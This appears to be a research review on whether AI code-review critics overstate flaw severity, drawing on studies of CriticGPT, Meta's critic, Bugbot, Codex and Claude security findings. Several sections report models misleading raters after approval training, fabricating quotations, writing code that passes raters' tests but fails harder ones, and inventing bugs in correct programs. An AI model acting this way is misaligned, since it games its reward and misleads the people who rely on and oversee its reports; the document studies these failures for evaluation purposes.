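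Even when forced to comment, however, the model could have described the error handling as a matter of style. But the reward model's scores were used to choose among the candidates, and if alarming versions scored higher, the search would have selected them even if the trained critic wrote them only occasionally. Someone with access to the model could test this by generating critiques of the same programs with and without search, then asking raters how serious each flaw really is. OpenAI has not published such a test.

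The researchers had collected severity ratings of the known bugs to compare inserted bugs with natural ones. Comparing those ratings with the severity a critic claimed for the same bugs would have given a first estimate of overstatement, though only for bugs known in advance. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique mostly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and rewrote them less often. Deleting is the right fix for an invented bug, but an overstated comment about a real flaw needs rewording, because deleting it loses the flaw too. The lower hallucination rate of these human-AI teams is therefore weak evidence that their critiques described severity accurately.

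### Critics trained on feedback since 2024

Few developers have since published error rates for critics trained on people's reactions. The closest parallel to CriticGPT comes from Meta. Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Code Quality Score*, describe a tool that reviews engineers' code changes for problems such as duplicated logic. They first trained a Llama model to imitate about 5,000 past reviews by Meta engineers. Developers then tried the model and gave each of its comments a thumbs up or down, with a written reason. (The researchers found developers more willing to do this than to compare two reviews.)

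The researchers used feedback on about 1,500 code changes to train a judge, a second model that scores review comments from 0 to 10. They then used its scores to build 8,400 pairs of better and worse comments, and trained the critic to prefer the better one in each pair. As with CriticGPT, the critic learned from human reactions only through a model trained to predict them.

They compared the critic's comments with a list of issues that at least two engineers had agreed on in about 80 code changes. The table shows their averages over ten runs. The matched-issues column is calculated from their figures.

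| Version of the critic | Issues reported | Precision | Recall | Issues matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 138 | 11.28% | 8.14% | about 16 |
| Imitation only | 130 | 11.14% | 7.62% | about 14 |
| Preferences only | 103 | 14.56% | 7.82% | about 15 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 131 | 13.48% | 9.25% | about 18 |

Training on preferences alone made the critic report a quarter fewer issues, and almost all the issues it dropped matched nothing on the list. Each training pair had exactly one comment on each side, so the pairs did not favour shorter reviews. Wong and colleagues found the drop surprising and had no good explanation for it. CriticGPT without search also became more selective after training on ratings. When the critic was trained by imitation first, the number of issues barely changed and both precision and recall rose slightly.

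These numbers are weak evidence about false alarms. The list started from issues that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported, so when the critic reports a real flaw that all three missed, it counts against the critic. A precision of 13% therefore doesn't mean that 87% of the comments were false. The versions also differ by only a few matched issues. The judge was a poor stand-in for the developers, agreeing with their thumbs up or down on 62% of test reviews, compared with 56% for the untrained Llama model and 50% for guessing.

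Meta's finished tool filters the critic's comments through the judge and a set of handwritten rules before anyone sees them, which raised precision to 78.20% and cut recall to 1.20%. By the same arithmetic, the tool showed about three comments in total per run across roughly 80 code changes. Wong and colleagues accepted the low recall because developers wanted the comments they saw to be valid and didn't mind missing others. About 60% of developers' reactions to the released tool were positive. The evaluation matched comments by type and explanation, but not by how serious they claimed the issue was.

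OpenAI's later reviewer for Codex shows the same tradeoff. According to Trębacz and colleagues, developers can instruct it to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or something in between. When people evaluated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, the specially trained version made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5 did with a default prompt and only the code change to read. The training aimed to reduce false alarms, but their post doesn't describe the reward, so the improvement can't be credited to human ratings. Tools and access to the whole repository also helped.

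Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports similar progress for its reviewer, Bugbot. Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that when Bugbot left beta in July 2025, developers were fixing 52% of its reported bugs before merging their code, and that the share later rose to 78%. Cursor counts the remainder as false positives. This measure can't detect exaggeration and may reward it, since a developer who fixes a small flaw because Bugbot called it serious raises the rate as much as one who fixes a serious flaw. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* describes a newer feature that turns developers' reactions and replies into rules for later reviews, so the same weakness could now affect what Bugbot learns.

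### Rewards without human ratings

Several recent experiments gave critics rewards that didn't come from human ratings, and some of these produced more false or superfluous claims. These results suggest that the problem often comes from what a reward leaves out. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model that writes critiques before it judges an answer. The researchers first rewarded it for covering the points in critiques that people had written, with no penalty for adding others. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse even as its reward rose. The researchers then switched to F1, which also penalizes extra points. With long enough training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to look for repetition.

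CriticGPT's contractors would probably have marked down padding and repetition, because they were told to favour concise critiques and could see when one comment repeated another. Human approval discourages padding better than a count of the points covered does, but it is probably no better at discouraging exaggerated severity, which is harder to spot.

*PreciseCoder* (2026) reports a related effect in models that repair code. The researchers measured how often the models left correct programs unchanged. Training that rewarded only passing unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, lowered that share from 30.6% to 19.3% in the smallest model and from 31.1% to 26.9% in the largest. The paper's own reward, which favours precise edits, raised it to 48.0% and 45.8% respectively, although the training data contained no correct programs. So training can make a model more likely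 to treat correct code as buggy even when no person approves its reports, and a reward for precision can reverse this.

Rewarding a critic for the improvements its critiques lead to doesn't solve the problem either. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried three rewards based on how well another model revised its answer after reading the critique, and none effectively improved the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

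Replacing the human raters with a language model has its own drawbacks. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* compared its method with critics trained on a language model's preferences between pairs of critiques. Those critics often wrote richer and more thorough analyses, but their suggestions were vaguer, and they occasionally made incorrect criticisms or criticized the wrong thing.

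### The one published figure on severity

The only published figure on overstated severity for a deployed critic seems to come from OpenAI. In its 2026 announcement of Codex Security, an agent that searches software for security holes, OpenAI wrote that it had reduced the rate of findings with over-reported severity by more than 90% during testing. False positives fell by more than 50% over the same period. OpenAI evidently tracks exaggerated flaws separately from invented ones and considers exaggeration common enough to be worth reducing.

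The announcement gives no starting rate, sample size or definition of over-reported severity. A 90% reduction would leave 5% of findings overstated if the original rate was 50%, and 0.5% if it was 5%. OpenAI doesn't attribute the improvement to any one change. It mentions checking suspected flaws in an isolated copy of the software and building a threat model, which describes what the system does and where it is exposed. It also says that when a user changes a finding's criticality, the agent can use that change to refine the threat model.

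That last kind of feedback is more specific than CriticGPT's overall score. A user who lowers a finding from critical to medium has corrected the severity claim itself, while a contractor who gives a critique 5 out of 7 may have objected to anything in it. If OpenAI published how often users lower and raise these ratings, that would show whether the agent overstates severity more often than it understates it.

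## Do people notice when an AI critic overstates a flaw?

Nobody has measured how often people notice when an AI critic overstates the severity of a real flaw. Researchers have measured related things, such as how many of a critic's comments raters accept, how often raters approve a wrong answer, and how often developers act on review comments at work. People accepted most of the comments, and when they judged claims with a known right answer, they missed between 30% and 70% of the wrong ones. Severity is harder to check than truth, so people probably miss exaggerations at least as often, but that is an inference.

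### What raters kept and what they changed

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some raters worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. Raters working alone found a flaw in 54% of model-written summaries and gave them an average quality rating of 5.6 out of 7. Raters with critiques found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

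The number of reported flaws rose at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor flaws. The raters assigned these levels themselves, so they were evidently willing to call a flaw minor after a model had pointed it out. The lower average rating is harder to interpret, because it could come from the few serious flaws that raters would otherwise have missed or from a longer list of small complaints that made the summary look worse.

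Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, but this is weak evidence that they let exaggerations through. A rater who thought a critique made a flaw sound too serious could leave the text unchanged and mark the flaw as minor in the separate severity field.

The researchers also checked whether the extra flaws were real by asking the people who had written the deliberately misleading summaries to judge each reported flaw as valid or not. The writers accepted 71% of the flaws from raters who saw the model's critiques and 73% from raters who didn't, so the critiques barely changed the proportion of invalid flaws.

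Raters with critiques reported about 70% more invalid flaws per summary than raters alone, and about 55% more valid ones. They reported 0.96 valid flaws per summary, compared with 0.62 for raters alone. Dividing by the shares judged valid gives totals of about 1.35 and 0.85, which leaves roughly 0.39 and 0.23 invalid flaws. If a critic earned reward for every critique that a rater adopted, it would earn some for the invalid ones too. The judges could only mark a flaw valid or invalid, so they would have counted a true complaint in alarming language as valid.

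The contractors in the CriticGPT study were less passive and often deleted comments from the critiques they started with. But McAleese and colleagues don't report why, so the deleted comments could have been invented bugs, nitpicks or exaggerations. The form's question about nitpicks comes closest to measuring how much a true flaw matters, and it was one of the questions on which contractors agreed less. If two contractors often disagree about whether a complaint is trivial, one of them will often accept a trivial complaint that a critic presents as serious.

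### The 24% and the 6%

In the CriticGPT study's test on "flawless" answers, raters marked down 24% of them after reading a critique and 6% without one. The 18-percentage-point gap could have three causes, and the test can't separate them.

The gap between 24% and 6% has three possible explanations. The critic may have found real problems that the first rater had missed. Its critiques may have convinced raters that a sound answer was bad or that a small flaw was a large one. The gap may also exist because the two groups of answers differed. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate set of "flawless" answers that the critic apparently hadn't filtered.

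The third cause alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose the critic reports a problem in 30 of every 100 "flawless" answers, and a second rater working alone would mark down 6 of the 100. If 5 of those 6 are among the 30, she would mark down 17% of the answers the critic had picked without reading a word of its critiques. Reading the critiques would then add 7 points instead of 18. (These numbers are invented, since the paper doesn't report how often the critic found a problem.)

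Someone would have to check each lowered score against the answer to tell whether the critique found a real flaw or merely persuaded the rater. A stronger test would also include critiques that the researchers know invent or exaggerate flaws, and measure how often raters still lower the score. OpenAI did neither in this test.

In the other 76% of cases, a rater read about a problem and did not lower the score much, so raters don't simply do what a critic suggests. Some of those problems were presumably false alarms, and others were real but small.

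In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues knew which answer was right because they used pairs of solutions to hard competition programming problems, where one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, with a critique of each solution but no way to run the code. They read about alleged flaws in both programs, though only one had failed the tests, so they had to judge which complaints mattered. They didn't do significantly better than contractors without critiques. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and the researchers think it couldn't spot such subtle bugs.

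### How often people miss a wrong claim

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured how raters' error rates in judging answers, not critiques, change when a model is trained on their approval. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

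The table gives the share of wrong answers that raters approved before and after training, for questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

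The models' real accuracy barely improved. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

The programming reward only imitated human approval. In a pilot, raters typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the raters' own tests but failed harder ones. It also wrote less readable code, which made raters rely on those tests more.

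The question-answering task is closer to what a critic does, because the model makes a claim and gives a person reasons to believe it. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. A critic that attached an invented consequence to a real bug would be doing something similar. But a review comment makes a narrower claim and points to a specific line, which makes it easier to check.

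Raters caught 59.0% of wrong answers before the model was trained on their approval and 34.9% after. They could likewise catch fewer of a critic's exaggerations after training, as in the earlier example of heavy training. The researchers also trained models on whether answers were correct, and those models misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from the approval reward rather than from training itself.

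Programmers also often misjudge short claims about code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model, which are lines of code stating something that should be true at that point, such as that a total is never negative. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both judgments. People may be more suspicious of a review comment than of an assertion, since a comment tells them they have made a mistake. But programmers who can't tell when they are wrong don't know which comments to recheck.

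Giving people more time to investigate may not solve this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from a system they knew was usually but not always right. In the second, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The first suggests a partial remedy. People who saw arguments for both possible answers judged more accurately when the system was wrong, though not overall. A critic could similarly include the best reason to think a flaw doesn't matter, but whether that would help readers judge severity is untested.

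### Developers with an AI review in front of them

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few controlled experiments on how reviewers use an AI review. The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review the code. Each developer worked in up to three ways: alone, starting from a GPT-4 review, or starting from a review that listed exactly the planted problems and that the researchers presented as automatic.

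Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had reported. (The average counts, 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8, give 81%, so the 89% is probably an average of the percentages for each review.) They kept practically all the planted problems in the third condition, which were certainly real, so they were a little more selective with GPT-4's issues. But the share they kept doesn't measure how often they caught a false or exaggerated issue, because we don't know how many of GPT-4's issues were false or exaggerated.

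Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate the severity of the issues from 1 (not necessary to fix before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted problems averaged 2.2. Among the other issues, those that developers found by themselves averaged 1.8 and those from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The GPT-4 reviews led developers to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. One of GPT-4's low-severity comments called the logic of a method sound and suggested adding explanation, which is trivial but not exaggerated. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people pass on nitpicks than that they pass on exaggerations.

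The two outside developers agreed only weakly about severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.315, although they gave opposite ratings (1 and 3) to just 5% of the issues. Scientists judging the significance of criticisms of papers had a similar level of agreement (0.31), though the two studies used different scales. Even an attentive reader therefore has no settled standard for deciding that a "critical" label is clearly wrong.

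The AI reviews also changed where developers looked. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who started from them added very little, ending with a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. GPT-4 missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. If a critic exaggerates a small flaw, the reader may spend time on it instead of on a flaw like that one.

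Several people who read the same critique may make the same mistake. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine learning paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and four readers, the narrower spread could be chance. But if reading the same critique does make people's ratings more alike, developers can't remove the effect of its exaggeration by averaging more ratings, because all the raters will have read it.

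### Comments on real projects

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 AI review comments from 341 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers marked 72.9% of comments from GitHub's own Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. However, developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so they may have fixed the flaw or just closed the comment.

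The rate at which developers resolve a tool's comments is also a poor measure of how serious the reported flaws are. Codex had the lowest rate, yet 88.6% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, where the program does the wrong thing. Only 18.1% of Copilot's resolved comments did, and many of its others suggested a different approach or better documentation. The best predictor of whether developers would act on a comment was whether it included a code change they could apply directly. They acted less often on long and complex comments. A company that trained its critic on how often developers resolve comments would therefore reward short comments with a ready-made fix, whether or not the flaw was as bad as the comment claimed.

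Developers usually say nothing about the comments they leave open. Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 got a reply. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 of these discussions by what the developer wrote:

| The developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment without marking it resolved | 114 |
| The code is meant to work this way | 112 |
| The comment is wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed or questioned the comment | 39 |
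| Needs more discussion | 36 |
| Handed the work to an agent or colleague | 31 |
| Will fix it later | 25 |
| An acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already handles it | 12 |
| Of little value | 11 |
| Unclassified | 4 |

The list has no category for comments that exaggerated a real flaw. The closest are the 44 cases in which the developer agreed that the flaw was real but put off the fix or called it an acceptable trade-off. These developers evidently judged the harm tolerable for now. Some of the comments may have described it as more serious than that, but the study didn't record whether they did.

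Developers' objections differed with experience. Core developers, the most active fifth in each project, replied that the code was meant to work that way in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for other developers. Other developers were more likely to call a comment wrong (19% against 11%) and more likely to accept it (32% against 19%). The two groups may have received different kinds of comments. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a newcomer can often see that a comment misreads the code, but needs to know the project to tell that a supposed flaw is harmless. A contractor who rates critiques of unfamiliar code is more like a newcomer.

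Many developers push back when they notice mistakes in AI code review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% said they dismissed or flagged inaccurate AI comments, and 11% had scaled back AI review after it proved too imprecise or badly presented. But 45% often saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't responded to, and 46% worried that relying on AI was making reviews shallower.

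### What deployed acceptance rates count

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their own engineers respond to AI review comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. In a separate breakdown, the rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. More than 80% of the reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive.

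These numbers are good evidence that many of the comments are useful. The researchers also saw fewer bug fixes after code had gone into the product, and a reviewer that only sounded convincing would be unlikely to achieve that. But the numbers are poor evidence of how severe the flaws are, because accepting a comment is often easier than disputing it.

For example, suppose a critic writes that a script's network request has no time limit and that this "will take down the service". The script is a small tool that one engineer runs by hand once a month, so the missing time limit could never take down a service. The flaw is real, though, and she can fix it in a minute. Explaining why the critic overstated it would take longer and gain her nothing, so she adds the time limit, and the comment counts as accepted. Accepting a comment takes even less effort at OpenAI, where Codex often helps make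 the change.

The 47% of comments that led to no change are just as ambiguous. Some will have been false alarms, others too minor to fix, and others correct but left for later. Rather than infer the reviewer's error rate from this figure, OpenAI had people evaluate the comments separately, which is a better method. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Someone who relies on the reviewer that much is unlikely to question its severity claims either.

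Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of findings from its own AI code reviewer as incorrect. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check them to filter out false positives and rank the rest by severity. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews report something, with an average of 7.5 issues.

The 1% is the share of findings that engineers marked incorrect, but Anthropic doesn't say how many findings they responded to at all. If they responded to one in ten and marked 8% of those incorrect, the overall figure would be 0.8%, because a false alarm that an engineer ignored would count the same as a finding the engineer agreed with. The real error rate could still be low, particularly since the agents check each bug before reporting it, but the published figure isn't enough to show that.

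It also covers only correctness. The reviewer labels each finding as "Important" (a bug that should be fixed before the code is merged), as a "Nit", or as a bug that existed before the change. An engineer who sees a nit labelled "Important" has no reason to mark the finding incorrect, because the flaw exists.

According to *Code Review*, the documentation for Anthropic's code review product, the company tunes the reviewer using counts of customers' reactions to its findings. Each finding has a thumbs-up button for useful findings and a thumbs-down button for wrong or noisy ones. The documentation doesn't describe how the tuning works, so the reactions may or may not serve as a training reward. An engineer who agrees with a finding but not with its label can't record that objection with either button. She can change what counts as "Important" by writing instructions in a file called REVIEW.md,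 but those apply only to her own project.

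## Do models overstate flaws without being trained on approval?

Yes, models not trained as critics have rejected correct programs and overrated the severity of real security flaws. ChatGPT also invented more bugs and nitpicked more than CriticGPT, which was trained on human ratings of critiques. But nearly all of these models had ordinary chat training, which also uses human ratings. A model can therefore exaggerate flaws without being trained on approval of its critiques, though training on approval of its other answers may have taught it to do so.

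Models could overstate flaws for several other reasons. The request may imply that there is a fault, or the required format may call for a critique when none is warranted. The model may not know how people use the software it reviews, and it may write at length about everything, including small flaws.

### Asking for a fault

The question "What is wrong with this answer?" implies that something is wrong. Saunders and colleagues' model, which had no approval reward, had to critique every summary, so when a summary was perfect it could only invent a flaw or criticize something trivial. CriticGPT's search procedure created similar pressure to report flaws.

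Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how much the wording of a request matters. They gave five chat models more than 1,400 short Python programs from three public benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. For each task there was a correct program and a version with a known bug. The models had to judge whether a program met a written requirement, without running it. Jin and Chen used three prompts:

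- **Direct:** answer yes or no.
- **Explain:** answer yes or no, then briefly give the reason.
- **Full:** answer yes or no. If the answer is no, explain why, pointing to particular lines, and then supply corrected code.

The table shows how often each model rejected a correct program on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Direct | Explain | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
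| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Across all models, benchmarks and prompts, the rate of wrong rejections ranged from 22.5% to 91.9%. The full prompt led to more wrong rejections than the direct prompt in all 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Asking only for an explanation had no consistent effect. The rate rose in eight pairings, fell in six and stayed the same in one. Adding a request for a fix raised the rate in 12 of the 15 pairings, with Llama as the exception.

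The models gave their verdict before the explanation, so the instructions alone must have changed the verdict, not the process of writing the explanation. One plausible reason is that the full prompt asks for two more tasks after a "no" and none after a "yes", which makes "no" look like the expected answer. Jin and Chen also suspect that detailed prompts bias models toward finding fault.

The stricter verdicts did catch more bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 buggy programs with the direct prompt and almost none with the full prompt. But it also rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184, or about 14 more false rejections for each additional bug it caught. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for pacemaker software, but most teams would soon stop reading reviews with that many false rejections.

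Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed a logic error, often without a checkable example. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were mostly inventing failures rather than nitpicking. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it had rejected code that its explanation described as fine.

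The study measured invented faults and didn't ask the models how serious each fault was. Some rejections may also have been reasonable, because a short description can allow more than one reading and the benchmark accepts only the intended one. That might partly explain why Claude, with the direct prompt, rejected 58.5% of correct programs on MBPP but 26.2% on HumanEval. Most of the models are also old, and Shen and colleagues' experiment suggests that recent reviewers that can run code invent far fewer defects.

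Running code also greatly reduced wrong rejections in Jin and Chen's study. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made the program worse. On average, the rate of wrong rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. A reviewer of new code would probably see smaller gains, because the tests included the benchmarks' own, which the correct programs pass by design.

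Approval could still be a cause even though the models weren't trained as critics. All five are chat models, and Jin and Chen didn't test versions of them from before chat training. Raters may well prefer a chatbot that spots problems to one that accepts an answer without criticism, which could have made the models quicker to object. But that wouldn't explain why the same model rejected so many more programs when the prompt changed.

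### Assuming the worst

Missing information can push severity upward as well. Feng and colleagues, who work at universities and not for a model developer, tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people to find security flaws. They compared the models' ratings with the CVSS score that the software's vendor and the reporter had agreed on. The best setup assigned the right severity level to 49.58% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%.

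The models' errors were usually overestimates. All 30 combinations of model and prompt scored at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and the worst scored 91.0% of them too high. There were exceptions to the pattern, though, including one combination that scored 47.9% of the reports too low and so at most 52.1% of them too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 reports with a low-severity flaw.

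Feng and colleagues read the models' reasoning on four reports in depth and found that the models often assumed the worst when a report left out facts, although assessors using CVSS are supposed to score only what the report supports. GPT-4o described its approach as conservative. The models also treated possible harm as if it had happened. In one report, a flaw let attackers overwrite files, and the reporter mentioned that they could use this to plant a program that gives them remote access. The agreed score counted no loss of confidential data, because the flaw itself exposes none, but every model that produced a usable rating put the loss at "high".

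*Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compared models' decisions about how urgently to handle security flaws with reference decisions from Vulnrichment, a US government programme. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose a more serious category than the reference more often than they chose the right one. The paper suggests that the models may be risk-averse, or that their training data may contain too many high-impact flaws. Training on approval could have encouraged risk aversion, since a rater is more likely to blame a model for missing a disaster than for warning about one that never comes. But models could also make these mistakes without an approval reward, because people write more about dangerous flaws than harmless ones, which could skew the training data.

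Models can also learn to exaggerate from the people who write the reports. Reporters on bug bounty platforms typically earn more for severe flaws, so they have a reason to describe the worst possible outcome. The score agreed by the vendor may reflect that too. For the report about changing an e-mail address without a password, the Huntr score was 8.1 and the US National Vulnerability Database score was 3.5. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 6.1, which was too low by the first reference and too high by the second. The two reference scores differed for three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues compared.

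Some of the missing information is in neither the report nor the code. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which severity judgments varied with the product and with the other reports in the same batch. A model that sees only the faulty function has to guess how people use the product, and if it guesses cautiously, it will overrate the flaw.

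### Severity labels from frontier models

The largest comparisons of severity labels come from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software. Anthropic hired outside security firms to check many of the findings. Anthropic is reporting on its own models, but the reference ratings come mostly from other people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, covers 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real, but they rated only 62.4% of the total as high or critical. By subtraction, 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, or 31%, were less serious than the model claimed. The sample included only findings the model rated high or critical, so this comparison could show which flaws it overrated but not which it underrated.

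Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard, which in November compared 1,868 severity ratings from Claude with those of the outside firms. This sample covers the whole scale:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

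Claude and the firms gave the same rating in 88.0% of cases. Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56. Most of the overrating was among the 302 flaws that Claude called critical, since the firms agreed on only 170 of them. Claude tended to underrate the flaws it called medium, of which the firms raised 35 and lowered 2. So Claude doesn't push every rating up, but its "critical" label is much less reliable than the 88% suggests.

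Of the 1,430 flaws in the table that Claude rated high or critical, the firms lowered only 57, or 4%, to medium or low, compared with 31% in the May sample. Claude's ratings may have improved, but selection probably explains much of the gap. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists flaws it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high flaws, so one that a firm had lowered to medium would be less likely to get onto the ledger.

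The firms' ratings may not be fully independent either. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude's rating comes before any outside review, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the firms see it before choosing their own. If they do, some of the agreement could come from the firms accepting a plausible number.

Anthropic attributes the firms' lower ratings to missing context, since maintainers often have their own severity rules that Claude doesn't see. That fits what Feng and colleagues found, but the published data can't confirm it. Garrity notes in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives each flaw's severity without the measurements behind it, and that assessors may have used different standards. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws.

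Maintainers have sometimes judged findings more harshly. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on most phones and computers, have reviewed two batches of findings from Anthropic's models. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a May report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. They judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. Reading the documentation might have prevented those three errors.

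In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 more. It rated one medium and the rest low, so it can hardly have exaggerated by using alarming labels. The maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

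Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only 5 qualified as vulnerabilities. The author, curl's longtime lead developer, considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". About 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. Some of the difference is because curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. The author also found many of the problems theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them.

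Comparisons on a four-level scale could miss this kind of exaggeration. Anthropic's scale starts at "low", and a real bug counts as valid even if maintainers would decline to fix it because it falls outside the threats they plan for. If Claude and an outside firm both rated such a bug "low", the dashboard would show agreement, even though the maintainers might not consider it a vulnerability.

In the November post, the author also complains that AI reports are excessively long however simple the issue is. A model that writes several paragraphs about a small bug may fill them with unlikely consequences, which are easy to add. Readers may also take a long report as a sign that the issue matters. These posts don't measure either effect, and long answers could come from training on human ratings if raters mistake length for effort.

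### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these comparisons can say how much approval contributes, because the models differ in too many ways and almost all of them had chat training. A cleaner test would start from one pretrained model that has never had training on human ratings. Researchers would first teach it to write critiques by imitating human examples, and then make three versions:

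- **The imitation critic** gets no further training.
- **The approval critic** trains on raters' overall scores for its critiques, through a reward model, as CriticGPT did.
- **The verified critic** gets the same amount of training, but earns its reward from reported flaws that a test or an expert has confirmed.

The last reward has to apply to individual flaws. DeepSeek's verifier for mathematical proofs, for example, could earn its reward by giving a proof the right score even when it had invented the issues it listed. The reward should also ignore severity. If it also rewarded accurate severity labels, and the verified critic exaggerated less than the critic trained on approval, the researchers couldn't tell whether approval had increased exaggeration in one critic or the severity reward had reduced it in the other.

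The researchers would then give all three critics the same mixture of clean and faulty work and let them answer that they found no flaws. The faulty work should contain natural mistakes, including many minor ones, because inserted bugs tend to be more severe and leave less room for exaggeration. The researchers would count the flaws each critic invents in the clean work.

For the real flaws, the reference would come from people who know the project. They would rate a neutral description of each flaw without seeing any critique, since alarming wording could sway them. With severity on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), a critic's average inflation would be

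$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)$$

where N is the number of real flaws it reports, ŝ is the severity it claims for each, and s is the experts' median rating. A positive value means that the critic overstates on average. Several experts should rate each flaw, because two people often disagree about severity. If the experts as a group are too strict or too lenient, I would be off by a similar amount for every critic, so the differences between critics would still be informative.

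A critic that leaves out minor flaws has fewer chances to exaggerate, so it could do better on those averages even if it labels flaws no more accurately. To check for this, the researchers could also give all three critics the same list of confirmed flaws and ask only for severity ratings.

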